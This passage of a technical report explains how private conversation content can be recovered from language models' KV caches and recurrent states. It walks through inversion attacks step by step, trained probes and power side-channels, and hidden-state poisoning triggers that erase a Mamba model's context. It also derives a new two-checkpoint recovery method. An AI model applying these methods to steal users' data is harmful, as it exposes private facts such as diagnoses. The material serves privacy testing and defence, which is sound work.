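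These models broke down on texts longer than those they were trained on. The larger ones could find a five-digit passkey with almost perfect accuracy in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was recent. Old content had stayed in the state and obscured newer content. A tester who asked such a model about the diagnosis and got nonsense might conclude that the diagnosis was gone, when the model had failed because its state retained too much.

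Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured this dependence on early text directly. Their metric, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's next-token probabilities $q$ after the full text with its probabilities when the first $t$ tokens are missing:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_x \big|\,q(x \mid x_{0:T}) - q(x \mid x_{t:T})\,\big|$$

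On this measure, 0 means the early tokens make no difference to the next prediction, and 1 is the maximum. A Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, tested at four times its training length, still depended strongly on the first tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu reduced this dependence with state passing, which starts each training text from the final state of an unrelated text. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 and depended less on the first tokens.

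Two models with the same architecture and state size can therefore differ greatly in how long they retain a diagnosis, depending on their training. Chen and colleagues exclude Gated DeltaNet from their study, so their thresholds do not transfer to Qwen. The clinic could compute Effective Remembrance for its own model by running a conversation with and without the opening, but in a hybrid the result would also include any contribution from the attention layers.

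### Copying and recall tests

Early evidence suggested that recurrent models retain earlier text poorly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, which found that Mamba has difficulty copying a text unless its state grows in proportion to the text's length. Transformers, which rely on attention, did better.

Recall can also fail in short texts if they contain many facts. In *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B between 15 and 160 key-value pairs, padded to 1,200 tokens. The model answered slightly more than 80% of questions correctly when there were few pairs, but recalled only a handful when there were many. Accuracy stopped depending on the number of pairs when the researchers split the text into chunks, gave each chunk its own state and answered from the most promising one. A single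 diagnosis among small talk is closer to the test with few pairs than to the test with many.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment suggests that training explains much of the older gap. They gave a DeltaNet language model the same passage twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. They supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the model could guess some tokens from the wording alone. At 2,048 tokens, the DeltaNet model scored 56% and a comparable attention model scored 95.4%. At 4,096 tokens, the DeltaNet model did little better than the 50% it scored without the original passage. After fine-tuning on copying, it scored 99.8% at that length with a state of the same size.

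The experiment shows that a fixed-size state can hold a long passage, but not that the model's state held the whole passage before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes both what a model stores in its state and how it retrieves it, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

How much earlier text a model reveals also depends on the prompt. On one set of trivia questions, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in the accompanying document with a different one, to check whether the model was using the document. A KDA model gave the replacement answer 14.4% of the time when asked the ordinary question, and 60.3% of the time when the prompt ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document. Beginning the patient's own sentence and letting the model finish it is therefore a much stronger test for leakage than asking the clinic's assistant "what is my condition?"

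Some update rules preserved early text less accurately than recent text. In single-layer copying tests, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention copied the first 16 slightly more accurately. With 4,096 random tokens to copy, Gated DeltaNet got 88% right and KDA only 48.5%, because training never stopped many of KDA's channels from fading. Different training may reduce such losses in future models. A KDA model whose training included repeated sentences throughout, and gave extra weight to predictions that need distant text, extracted facts from documents almost as well as an ordinary attention model.

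### What the state does in a hybrid

All of these models had to rely on their recurrent layers. A hybrid can instead look things up with attention, which changes the role of its recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model read a context, kept either its KV cache or its recurrent state and convolution history, and then asked a question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of replies in the requested language or character.

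| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | State only | KV cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | State only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a small dictionary | 100 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| Name the item at a position in a list | 100 | 0 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 83 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 70 | 1 | 94 | 79 | 1 |
| Keep up a persona | 69 | 49 | 14 | 71 | 28 | 6 |

Scores stayed at zero even with very short lists, so lack of space does not explain them. Seven other models, including Kimi Linear, scored at most 2% on exact lookup. The persona results were less consistent across models. In the two larger Falcon models, the KV cache carried the persona better than the recurrent state did.

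Removing half of a model's memory could confuse it. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both halves came from normal reading. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and asked for answers in different languages. In at least 99% of cases, the Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B models gave the value from the KV cache's context in the language requested in the recurrent state's context.

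The recurrent state also produced false memories. The models read lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and were asked whether the word "sleep" had appeared. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B said yes to 98% of words that had appeared, 87% of related words that had not, and 10% of unrelated words. With only the KV cache, it made no false claims. The same model sometimes accepted "sunlight" after a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight".

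If these results carry over to the clinic, a test of whether a patient mentioned epilepsy, using only the recurrent state, could return a yes after a chat about seizures and neurologists without the word "epilepsy". A yes would therefore be weak evidence of the exact word but good evidence of the topic, which is often what a patient wants to keep private.

The state may still hold the facts that score zero in the table. Afendulev and colleagues say that they measured how each part affects the model's answers, not everything it encodes, and they leave trained probes to future work. Fu and colleagues trained classifiers, which are probes of this kind, and did find private facts. A hybrid model may not have learned to retrieve a fact from its recurrent state, but an attacker can train a classifier to do it.

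Afendulev and colleagues also warn of a testing error that would make any state look safe. When the next question arrives as a block of several tokens, much of the public code for hybrid models ignores the restored recurrent state without an error message, so the model answers as if it had read nothing before the question. They check every setup by comparing the output scores from the restored state with those from a state of zeros, and a leakage test that finds nothing needs the same check. For one model, the two sets of scores were identical until they fed in the question one token at a time.

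### Sudden loss

A state can also lose much of its earlier content within a few tokens. In an attack called hidden-state poisoning, a short phrase makes a recurrent model overwrite much of what it has stored, through the same gates that cause ordinary fading. Six tokens that each push a gate down to 0.3 leave $0.3^6$, or 0.07%, of the earlier content, which is less than would remain after 4,096 tokens with the gate at a steady 0.999.

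Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, searched for such phrases. Their best six-token trigger made the state of Mamba-2.8B's first layer almost the same whether or not a scientific abstract came before it. They also wrote seven triggers in ordinary language, placed each between one abstract and six unrelated abstracts, and asked true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The average score fell by 62%, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

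Baseline accuracy was only 0.242, which left little room for a drop, but five of the seven triggers still lowered it by a statistically clear 5 to 8 percentage points. SmolLM3-3B, an attention model with near-perfect scores, was unaffected. In a larger set of triggers, a fake system message saying that the content was safe and permanently kept lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a version saying that it was deleted, so the model was not simply following an instruction to forget.

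Among newer designs, Mamba-2 sometimes did worse and sometimes better with the seven triggers, although a targeted search found others that reduced its performance to chance. The seven barely affected Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid, probably because its attention layers could still access the abstract.

The clinic should not use such a phrase to delete the diagnosis. Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer questions, but a probe can still find a fact when the model fails to answer. In a hybrid, the phrase would also leave the KV cache intact.

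## Reconstructing the exact text from internal values

The clinic's saved state probably has room for the whole chat, but the words may not be recoverable from it. The most demanding test is to try to reconstruct what the patient typed from the saved numbers alone, which researchers call inversion. Inversion works very well on attention models, often recovering the text word for word. Nobody appears to have published a recovery of long text from a recurrent state alone. How reassuring that is depends on what the successful attacks need and how much of it a recurrent state supplies.

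### From one vector per text to one vector per token

Early inversion researchers attacked text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a sentence or document so that software can search by meaning. Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that these vectors expose sensitive attributes of the text, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered the text itself. Their method, as Słowikowski and Majewski explain in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), trains a second model to refine a guess until the guess's embedding matches the target.

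An attacker can get much more than one vector from a language model, because every layer produces a separate vector for every token. Researchers call these vectors hidden states, but this section calls them token vectors to distinguish them from the recurrent state. Token vectors leave the device that computed them when, for example, a phone runs the first few layers of a model and sends the results to a server that runs the rest.

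### Guess, compute, compare

Suppose a thief has the token vectors that layer 16 produced for "I have epilepsy", and also has the model's weights. The attack goes one token at a time:

1. Run the model on every token in the vocabulary, each as a one-token text, and record the vector that layer 16 produces.
2. Compare these with the first stolen vector. Only "I" matches, so fix "I" as the first token.
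3. Run the model on "I" followed by every possible second token, compare with the second stolen vector, and fix "have".
4. Continue to the end.

An attacker can recover the text one token at a time because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 6.4 million guesses, whereas guessing the whole text at once could take up to 128,000^50.

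Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) made the method practical in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. Graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run, so a correct guess rarely matches the stolen vector exactly. The researchers therefore accept the first token whose vector is close enough. They also use a language model to rank the tokens and try the likely ones first, which cuts the search to about 100 tokens per position. Recovering a 50-token prompt then takes around two minutes.

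They tested six layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens. The attack recovered every text exactly from Gemma and at least 99.7% from Llama. In smaller tests, it also recovered nearly all prompts of more than 200 tokens. Most errors occurred when the shortcut accepted a wrong token that was close enough before the attack had tried the right one. The team's conference paper, *Hidden No More* (2025), presents this kind of attack as a general risk for models with public weights.

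### Why two texts don't produce the same vector

The attack would fail if different texts often led to the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for transformers this practically never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final layer's vector at the last token of text $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. The theorem is

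$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

with probability one, under these conditions:

- The model is a transformer in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that covers common activation functions such as GELU.
- Its initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution.
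- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two texts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one set of weights that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first case. For instance, if the texts first differ at an early token, an attention head can be set so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different vectors with probability one. This remains true after training because gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any.

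Exceptions include a model in which someone has given two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't cover rounding, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly in about five billion pairs of texts and found none. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

Their algorithm, SipIt, uses the same guess-and-compare loop but uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next. It needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per token, and it tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with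 weights rounded to 4 bits.

According to the theorem, the last vector alone identifies the whole text, but the SipIt algorithm requires the vector at every position to reconstruct it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector to future work.

### Long prompts and imperfect recovery

An attacker can also search the space of token embeddings instead of testing tokens one by one. Słowikowski and Majewski start with an arbitrary point in that space, move it gradually until the model's output matches the stolen vector, and then find the nearest real token. At its most accurate setting, this method recovered 96 of 100 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, while SipIt recovered all 100 and ran about 47 times as fast.

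With the slower method, the attacker can feed each token back through the model after fixing it and measure how well it reproduces the stolen vector. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch for correct and incorrect reconstructions differed by about ten orders of magnitude, so an attacker can tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original. Errors were concentrated in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close to many others. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably. If the same holds in larger models, an attacker is less likely to get "epilepsy" wrong than most other words.

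In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) extended the search to long prompts by adjusting the embeddings at all positions together. In deep layers the gradients become too large for this to work directly, so they expressed each embedding as a combination of basis vectors, which kept the search stable. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of original tokens that were recovered with the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct.

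That is close to the full text, but every long prompt recovered from this Llama model contained at least one error. In one mental health prompt, "friend" became "boyfriend" because the two words have similar embeddings. Such errors would do little to protect a patient, since a near-synonym of a diagnosis still reveals the diagnosis. Results also depend on the model. The best setting for Qwen2.5-Coder exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one set of coding problems.

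Dong and colleagues also attacked models whose weights they treated as unavailable. They ran their own prompts through the target model, collected the token vectors, and trained a second model to translate vectors into text. The attack scored up to 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but did much worse when the victim's texts were unlike the training texts.

### Attacks on the KV cache

The clinic doesn't normally store token vectors, but it does store a KV cache, which also has separate entries for each token. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of recovering text from a KV cache.

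The first method uses algebra to undo a layer's computation. A layer computes keys and values by multiplying each token vector by a weight matrix, so an attacker can try to reverse the multiplication. This worked almost perfectly on the first layer of an older model, LLaMA-7B, but failed on most newer models because their key and value matrices are not square and have no exact inverse.

The second method is guess-and-compare, using cache entries instead of token vectors. It needs the cache from any one layer. Luo and colleagues first ran their own texts through the model to learn how closely a correct guess matches. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how much of the original wording the method recovered in the right order.

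| Model under attack | Weights the attacker has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| A fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | The original LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.868 | 0.122 | 0.479 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Without that preparation, scores with the right weights ranged from 0.355 to 0.842, partly because one wrongly accepted token disturbs every later comparison. Privately fine-tuning a public model gives some protection, mostly in the deeper layers. The attack fails completely with unrelated weights.

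In the third attack, which needs no mathematics, the thief loads the complete cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content". This recovered less of the wording, with an average score of 0.42, but often enough of it to reveal the conversation's topic. Someone who steals a whole session file from the clinic would probably try this attack first.

First-layer values are even easier to read. As Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, point out, they depend on nothing but the token itself:

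$$v(t) = W_V\,N(E[t]) + \beta_V$$

Here $E[t]$ is the embedding of token $t$, $N$ is the layer's normalisation, and $W_V$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed weights. An attacker can compute this vector once for every token in the vocabulary and look up stolen entries in the resulting table. Yi and colleagues used such a table to recover the set of tokens in each cache block, even when a published scrambling defence was on.

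All these experiments used attention-only models. Whether the attacks also work on a hybrid's KV cache depends on its design. In Qwen's hybrids, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, so even that layer's cache entries depend on previous text, and a simple dictionary should fail. Falcon-H1 has attention in its first layer, so a dictionary should work there. Guess-and-compare should work on both, because recurrent layers also process text strictly from left to right and the thief can run each guess through them. For a complete saved session, the clinic should assume that a thief with the weights can read the conversation from the KV cache. Whether the recurrent state can be inverted matters when the KV cache is missing, for example because the clinic deleted it or someone intercepted only the recurrent part of a transfer.

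### What is missing from a single recurrent state

Guess-and-compare requires the weights, a model that reads from left to right, and something to check each token against. An open-weight recurrent model meets the first two requirements, but a single saved state doesn't meet the third because it is one sum over all the tokens.

A thief who has only the final state can't check guesses one token at a time. Suppose they correctly guess that the first token was "I". With token vectors, the guess would match the first stolen vector. But the final state also depends on the later tokens, so a state computed from "I" alone won't match it. The thief must guess the whole text to get a match. A ten-token message from a vocabulary of 250,000 has about 10⁵⁴ possibilities, compared with 2.5 million guesses if each token can be checked separately. Checking a short list of suspected messages is still easy,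 as in the two-number example.

Optimisation might avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues adjust all positions together, and in principle one could do the same to match a single recurrent state. But every token would have to be recovered from that one state, after fading and interference had weakened the traces of older tokens. How well this would work is an open question.

The injectivity theorem doesn't settle whether exact text can be recovered from a recurrent state. Its proof is for transformers and relies on an attention head to separate texts that differ at an early token. The smoothness argument may well extend to recurrent layers, whose gates are also smooth functions, but the attention step would need a replacement. Even then, the result would assume exact arithmetic. Under a steady gate of 0.99, a token's contribution shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁸ of its original size after 4,096 tokens,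 which is too small for a 32-bit number to register next to newer content.

Still, recurrence alone does not rule out exact recovery. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a simple recurrent network whose final state determines every input exactly. Its state is divided into slots, and each new input goes into the top slot and pushes the older ones down. Because the slots never mix, one can read the inputs back in order, provided that the network's activation function is invertible and its input weights lose no information.

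However, this state needs a slot for every input, so it has to be as long as the text, much like a KV cache. Dobson and Ragni measured ordinary recurrent networks with 200 numbers in their state and found that past inputs influenced the state along far fewer than 200 independent directions. Inputs that push the state in the same direction are hard to tell apart afterwards. These were small networks of an older type, not language models, and the gated delta rule may preserve more.

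### What two checkpoints reveal

A second checkpoint can allow a comparison that is impossible with a single state. The following attack is derived from the gated delta rule, and no one has reported it.

If a thief has the states just before and just after one token, they can fade the earlier state by the decay and subtract it from the later one:

$$S_t - a_t S_{t-1} = k_t u_t^{\top}, \qquad u_t = b_t\,(v_t - a_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t)$$

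The old conversation drops out, apart from the correction inside $u_t$. What remains is a single outer product, a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of the key $k_t$. Since keys have length 1, the thief can read off the key from any nonzero column, except for its sign. Rearranging the second equation then gives the value:

$$v_t = a_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t + u_t / b_t$$

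In the earlier two-number example, the state was (4.5, 3) before the appointment message and (2.64, 0.52) after it, with no decay in between. The difference is (−1.86, −2.48), which is −3.1 times (0.6, 0.8), so the key was (0.6, 0.8). The earlier state returns 5.1 for that key, so at full write strength the value must be 5.1 − 3.1 = 2. The thief has recovered exactly what the layer wrote for the message. Reversing the signs of both the key and the value would describe the same write.

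In a full-sized layer, the thief doesn't need to know the decay in advance, because they can try different decays until the difference is a single outer product. At most one decay will work if the earlier state has rank at least 3, meaning it takes at least three outer products to build. If two decays worked, subtracting one result from the other would leave a multiple of the earlier state built from at most two outer products, which contradicts its rank. The write strength $b_t$ stays unknown, so the thief knows the value only up to that factor.

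The thief can again use guess-and-compare to turn the key and value back into a token. In the first recurrent layer of Qwen3.8-27B, both depend only on the current token and the three before it, which the short convolution mixes in. A thief who knows those three can compute the key and value for every possible next token and pick the match. A thief with two complete session checkpoints can skip the algebra by loading the earlier one, feeding in each possible token and seeing which reproduces the later one.

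The last three tokens before any checkpoint may be easy to find. The checkpoint stores their inputs to the convolution separately, and in the first layer each input depends only on its own token. A dictionary like the one for first-layer values should therefore identify all three.

Separating the tokens becomes harder when the checkpoints are further apart. For checkpoints at tokens $s$ and $t$, Wang and colleagues write the difference as a sum of the updates in between:

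$$S_t - \gamma_{s,t} S_s = \sum_{i=s+1}^{t} \gamma_{i,t}\, k_i u_i^{\top}$$

Here $\gamma_{i,t}$ is the total decay from token $i$ to token $t$. A sum of two or more outer products can be split up in infinitely many ways, so the thief can no longer read off individual keys. They can still test a guess, because the key of a token that was present should normally be a combination of the difference's columns. Most wrong keys fail this test when fewer than 128 tokens separate the checkpoints. With 128 or more, the columns can cover every direction in a 128-component key space, in which case every guess passes. PrefixChain's records are 256 tokens apart and heavily compressed, so this test does not help with them.

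Some serving software holds states one token apart during speculative decoding, but those states cover the tokens the model is writing. Prefill processes the patient's message in large chunks, normally without saving a state after every token. A diagnosis in that message would therefore be exposed in this way mainly if the model repeated it in a reply.

Rounding also limits the method. If a service stores states in the common 16-bit format BF16, each entry can be off by up to about 0.4%. Subtracting two nearly equal states leaves those errors in place, and they could hide a weak write.

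### No published recovery of long text

A non-exhaustive search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no attack that recovers long text word for word from a recurrent state alone. The November literature review by Fu and colleagues is consistent with this. They cite work that reconstructs text from embeddings, token vectors and KV caches, but the studies they cite on recurrent states cover poisoning, the separate roles of attention and recurrence, and attempts to hide a record from the model. Their own experiments recover facts, response rules and personal attributes, not full texts.

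The closest results are mixed. The toy Mamba model of Koren and colleagues and the DeltaNet model that Lindqvist and Orvieto fine-tuned on copying suggest that a state can hold exact text when training rewards it. But the released hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested almost never returned an exact item from their recurrent state alone. If the KV cache were removed and such a model were told to repeat the conversation, it would therefore probably produce the topic or tone instead of the wording.

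The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that a state is safe. Large hybrid models have been widely available for little more than a year, and most security research on their states is only months old. Token vectors also seemed hard to invert until researchers tried checking one token at a time.

The clinic can run its own test on invented conversations. It should start with the KV cache, where guess-and-compare ought to succeed, to confirm that the attack code works. Then it should remove the cache and repeat the attack on the final recurrent state, and then on any earlier checkpoints its software keeps. Each time, it should check whether the attack recovered the diagnosis as well as what share of the tokens it got right, because a reconstruction can get 95% of the tokens right and miss the diagnosis, or recover the diagnosis and almost nothing else.

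## Inferring private facts from part of the state or from power use

A thief doesn't need a patient's exact words if they can infer from the saved state that the diagnosis was epilepsy rather than asthma. The most direct evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who inferred private facts from less than 0.2% of a model's recurrent state, without using the KV cache. They also inferred such facts from the power that hardware draws while it processes the state, which an attacker can do without seeing the state itself.

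### How the probe works

The attacker knows which model the victim uses and can run it. The attack then takes four steps:

1. Write many conversations with known answers, some in which the user has one condition and some in which the user has another.
2. Run the model on each conversation and record the same small sample of state values.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer from those values.
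4. Record the same values from the victim's state and apply the probe.

The probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the recorded values, and picks the answer with the highest score. This type of probe, a ridge classifier, finds its weights $W$ and offsets $c$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i - c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ contains the recorded values for person $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. With 8,192 values and only a few hundred people to train on, the probe can match its training answers by chance. The penalty limits this, but only results on new people show whether the probe has learned anything.

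Fu and colleagues also made the readings coarser by converting each value to an 8-bit code and keeping only the number of 1s in it, from 0 to 8. For example, the value 1 gives a reading of 3, 2 gives 1, and both 1.5 and −1 give 4. The power a circuit draws often depends on how many bits are 1, so these readings roughly imitate what a physical measurement might show.

### Four-way guesses from 0.17% of the state

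For Qwen3.5-2B, the researchers wrote histories for 384 training people and 128 test people, then repeated the experiment with a second set. Each history gave the person one of four private conditions and one of four secret "vault words". It also told the model which of four possible replies to give to each of three commands, PING, STATUS and VERIFY. The test histories used different sentence patterns from the training histories. The researchers recorded the state after a neutral exchange, before any commands or questions about the secrets.

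| What the probe predicted | First run | Second run | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 84% | 89% | 25% |
| Vault word | 43% | 34% | 25% |
| Reply to PING | 50% | 48% | 25% |
| Reply to STATUS | 43% | 44% | 25% |
| Reply to VERIFY | 35% | 41% | 25% |
| Condition and vault word together | 37% | 30% | 6% |
| All three replies together | 8% | 10% | 2% |

The result for the condition is strong, but the result for the vault word is much less certain. The weaker run got the word right for 43 of 128 people, when guessing would get about 32. A small sample can therefore reveal much more about one fact than about another from the same history, so failing to recover one fact is weak evidence about the others.

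All the predictions in a run used the same 8,192 values, about half as many as a single head of one recurrent layer holds. An insider who can read one of several GPUs would normally have far more. A thief could also keep a small sample and later train a probe for a question they hadn't thought of when they took it. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues fixed the sample size using the condition, the vault word and the PING reply, and only then trained probes for STATUS and VERIFY. These were right for 47 and 45 of 128 new people, and both results were statistically significant, though modest.

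The researchers ran similar tests on IBM's Granite-4.0-H-350M, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, with 32 test people and two sessions for each. They added random noise to the 0-to-8 readings to see how precise an attacker's measurements had to be:

| Typical size of the noise | Private condition | Response rule | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69–83% | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 49–55% | 89–91% | 25% |
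| 2 | 37–42% | 69–71% | 25% |

The probe may have achieved its perfect score for the rule by picking up the reply that Granite was about to give, because Fu and colleagues recorded Granite's state after the user had sent the command and just before the model replied. They recorded Qwen's state before any command, which makes the Qwen result a better test of stored instructions.

Choosing which values to read also helps an attacker. With 32 values selected using the training labels, the probe still identified the condition 75% of the time in both Granite runs. In the first run, these values came from 14 layers. The values that revealed the response rule came mostly from the last two recurrent layers. Deleting or encrypting only a few layers could therefore protect one kind of information and leave another exposed.

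### After 24 more turns

Fu and colleagues tested whether a probe still works after the conversation moves on, as when the clinic's patient turns to parking and appointment times. They trained the probe on Qwen's early state and applied it, unchanged, after 4, 12 and 24 turns of public conversation. At 24 turns, when the histories were about 950 tokens long, it identified the condition for 42% of people and the response rule for 45%.

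The control histories had the same public conversation and the same number of tokens, but a different private condition and none of the original rules. On these histories, the probe got 21% of the original conditions and 26% of the original rules right. The 21% probably makes the contrast look a little too large, because correctly reading the replacement condition counts as an error and can push the score below the 25% expected from guessing. The fairer comparison for the condition is 42% against 25%.

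The remaining signal is clear across a group but weak for any one person. If a probe's errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers, a guess with 86% accuracy carries about 1.2 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four conditions, while a guess with 42% accuracy carries about 0.1 bits. The state may still hold the rest, because later tokens can change where and how it stores a fact, and this probe was trained only on the early arrangement. An attacker could train a new probe on states from that later point in the conversation.

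Accuracy for the condition also fell unevenly. It dropped after the first public turns but stayed above the control to the end, so an operator can't assume that each further turn makes the state safer by a fixed amount.

### Age from what people write

A state can also reveal facts that the user never stated. To test this, Fu and colleagues used SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 invented online comments by 300 invented authors. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues made the set, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), by giving language models profiles with attributes such as age, occupation and birthplace and having them discuss everyday topics in forum threads. They told the models to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes outright.

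The probe did not receive an author's comments, only 8,192 raw values from Qwen's state after the model had read them. Its age estimates for new authors were off by an average of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age of the training authors. The probe came within five years for 48% of authors, twice the rate of the median guess. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer.

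Attributes may be harder to infer from real people's writing, since nobody instructs them to write like their profile. But Yukhymenko and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat earlier experiments on inferring attributes from text, and reached the same conclusions with invented comments as with real ones. For the clinic, this means that deleting every sentence that names a patient's age would not necessarily remove the age from the state.

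### Moving a state into another conversation

A probe shows that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, Fu and colleagues used the state swap described earlier. They paired conversations that contained different instructions for replying to VERIFY, copied the recurrent state from one conversation, the donor, into the other, and only then sent the command.

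They measured how far this shifted the model's scores towards the donor's reply and away from the original one. The shift went in the expected direction in all 384 pairs and averaged 1.81 logits, the units of the model's raw scores, which multiplies the odds of the donor's reply relative to the original by about 6. The factor was about 10 with no public conversation in between, and still about 5 after 24 turns. Copying a conversation's state back into the same conversation changed nothing.

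The last six of Qwen's 18 recurrent layers accounted for nearly all of the effect. Copying the convolution history as well did not change the average effect. The shift in Granite was larger, at 7.5 logits, but the researchers made that swap after the command rather than before it.

This shows that the state influences the model's choice even when the KV cache contains a conflicting instruction. The reply may not always change, because a six-fold change in the odds may be too small to overcome that instruction.

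### Why a probe can find what the model can't look up

Afendulev and colleagues found that hybrids returned no exact items when they had only their recurrent state. Their results seem to conflict with the probe results above because the two experiments test different uses of the state. To look something up, the model has to form a query that matches the stored key, then turn the result into the right word. A probe can instead read the state in any direction that separates the labelled examples.

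In the earlier two-number example, the state after all three messages was (2.64, 0.52) with the diagnosis and (−0.24, 2.68) without it. Reading either state with the appointment's key, (0.6, 0.8), returns exactly 2, so a model that used only this query could not distinguish them. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first can, because it gets 2.12 with the diagnosis and −2.92 without it.

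The state transplants also fit this explanation. They changed an instruction about how to reply, and Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state does control this kind of content. Fu and colleagues did not show that the model itself could retrieve the condition or the vault word from the state.

Other studies also distinguish what a state contains from how the model uses it. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) read words from the states of Mamba models with a method that needs no labelled secrets. They ran 1,000 ordinary texts through a model, measured how small changes in the state affected the model's final internal values, and used the average effect to translate a state into likely words. After the models read a list of 80 words, the method recovered about 7 of them from Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 by one count and about 18 by another. For Nemotron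 3.5, a hybrid model, the first count was about 3. An attacker with the weights could use such a method to look for topics they hadn't thought of.

Wang and Reid also edited concepts inside the models, for example replacing Brazil with Mexico. The best method almost always got Mamba-2 to rank the new concept among its five most likely next words. But the models rarely used an edited concept to work out something else, such as the language spoken in the new country. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) similarly reports that hiding a statement's attention entries stopped Kimi Linear from giving the exact answer, although testing suspected answers could still detect the statement's influence.

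Training affects how much a model retrieves from its state. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about long texts, controlling whether it could use attention, its recurrent state or both to retrieve information from the text. The model answered 30.2% correctly with both, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the recurrent state alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised the attention-only score to 25.0% but left the state-only score almost unchanged at 5.0%. Adding training passes that blocked attention to the earlier text taught the model to use its state substantially more. If the clinic fine-tunes its model in this way, it can't rely on a leakage test of the original model.

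Some released hybrids already do a limited kind of lookup. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, gave models stories such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden" and asked where the ball was. They then replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with a version in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7. The original answer was still the most likely, so a test that only counts correct answers would have missed the effect. All four use Mamba-2 layers, and Kale and colleagues did not test this in a model with the gated delta rule.

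### From four choices to a real patient

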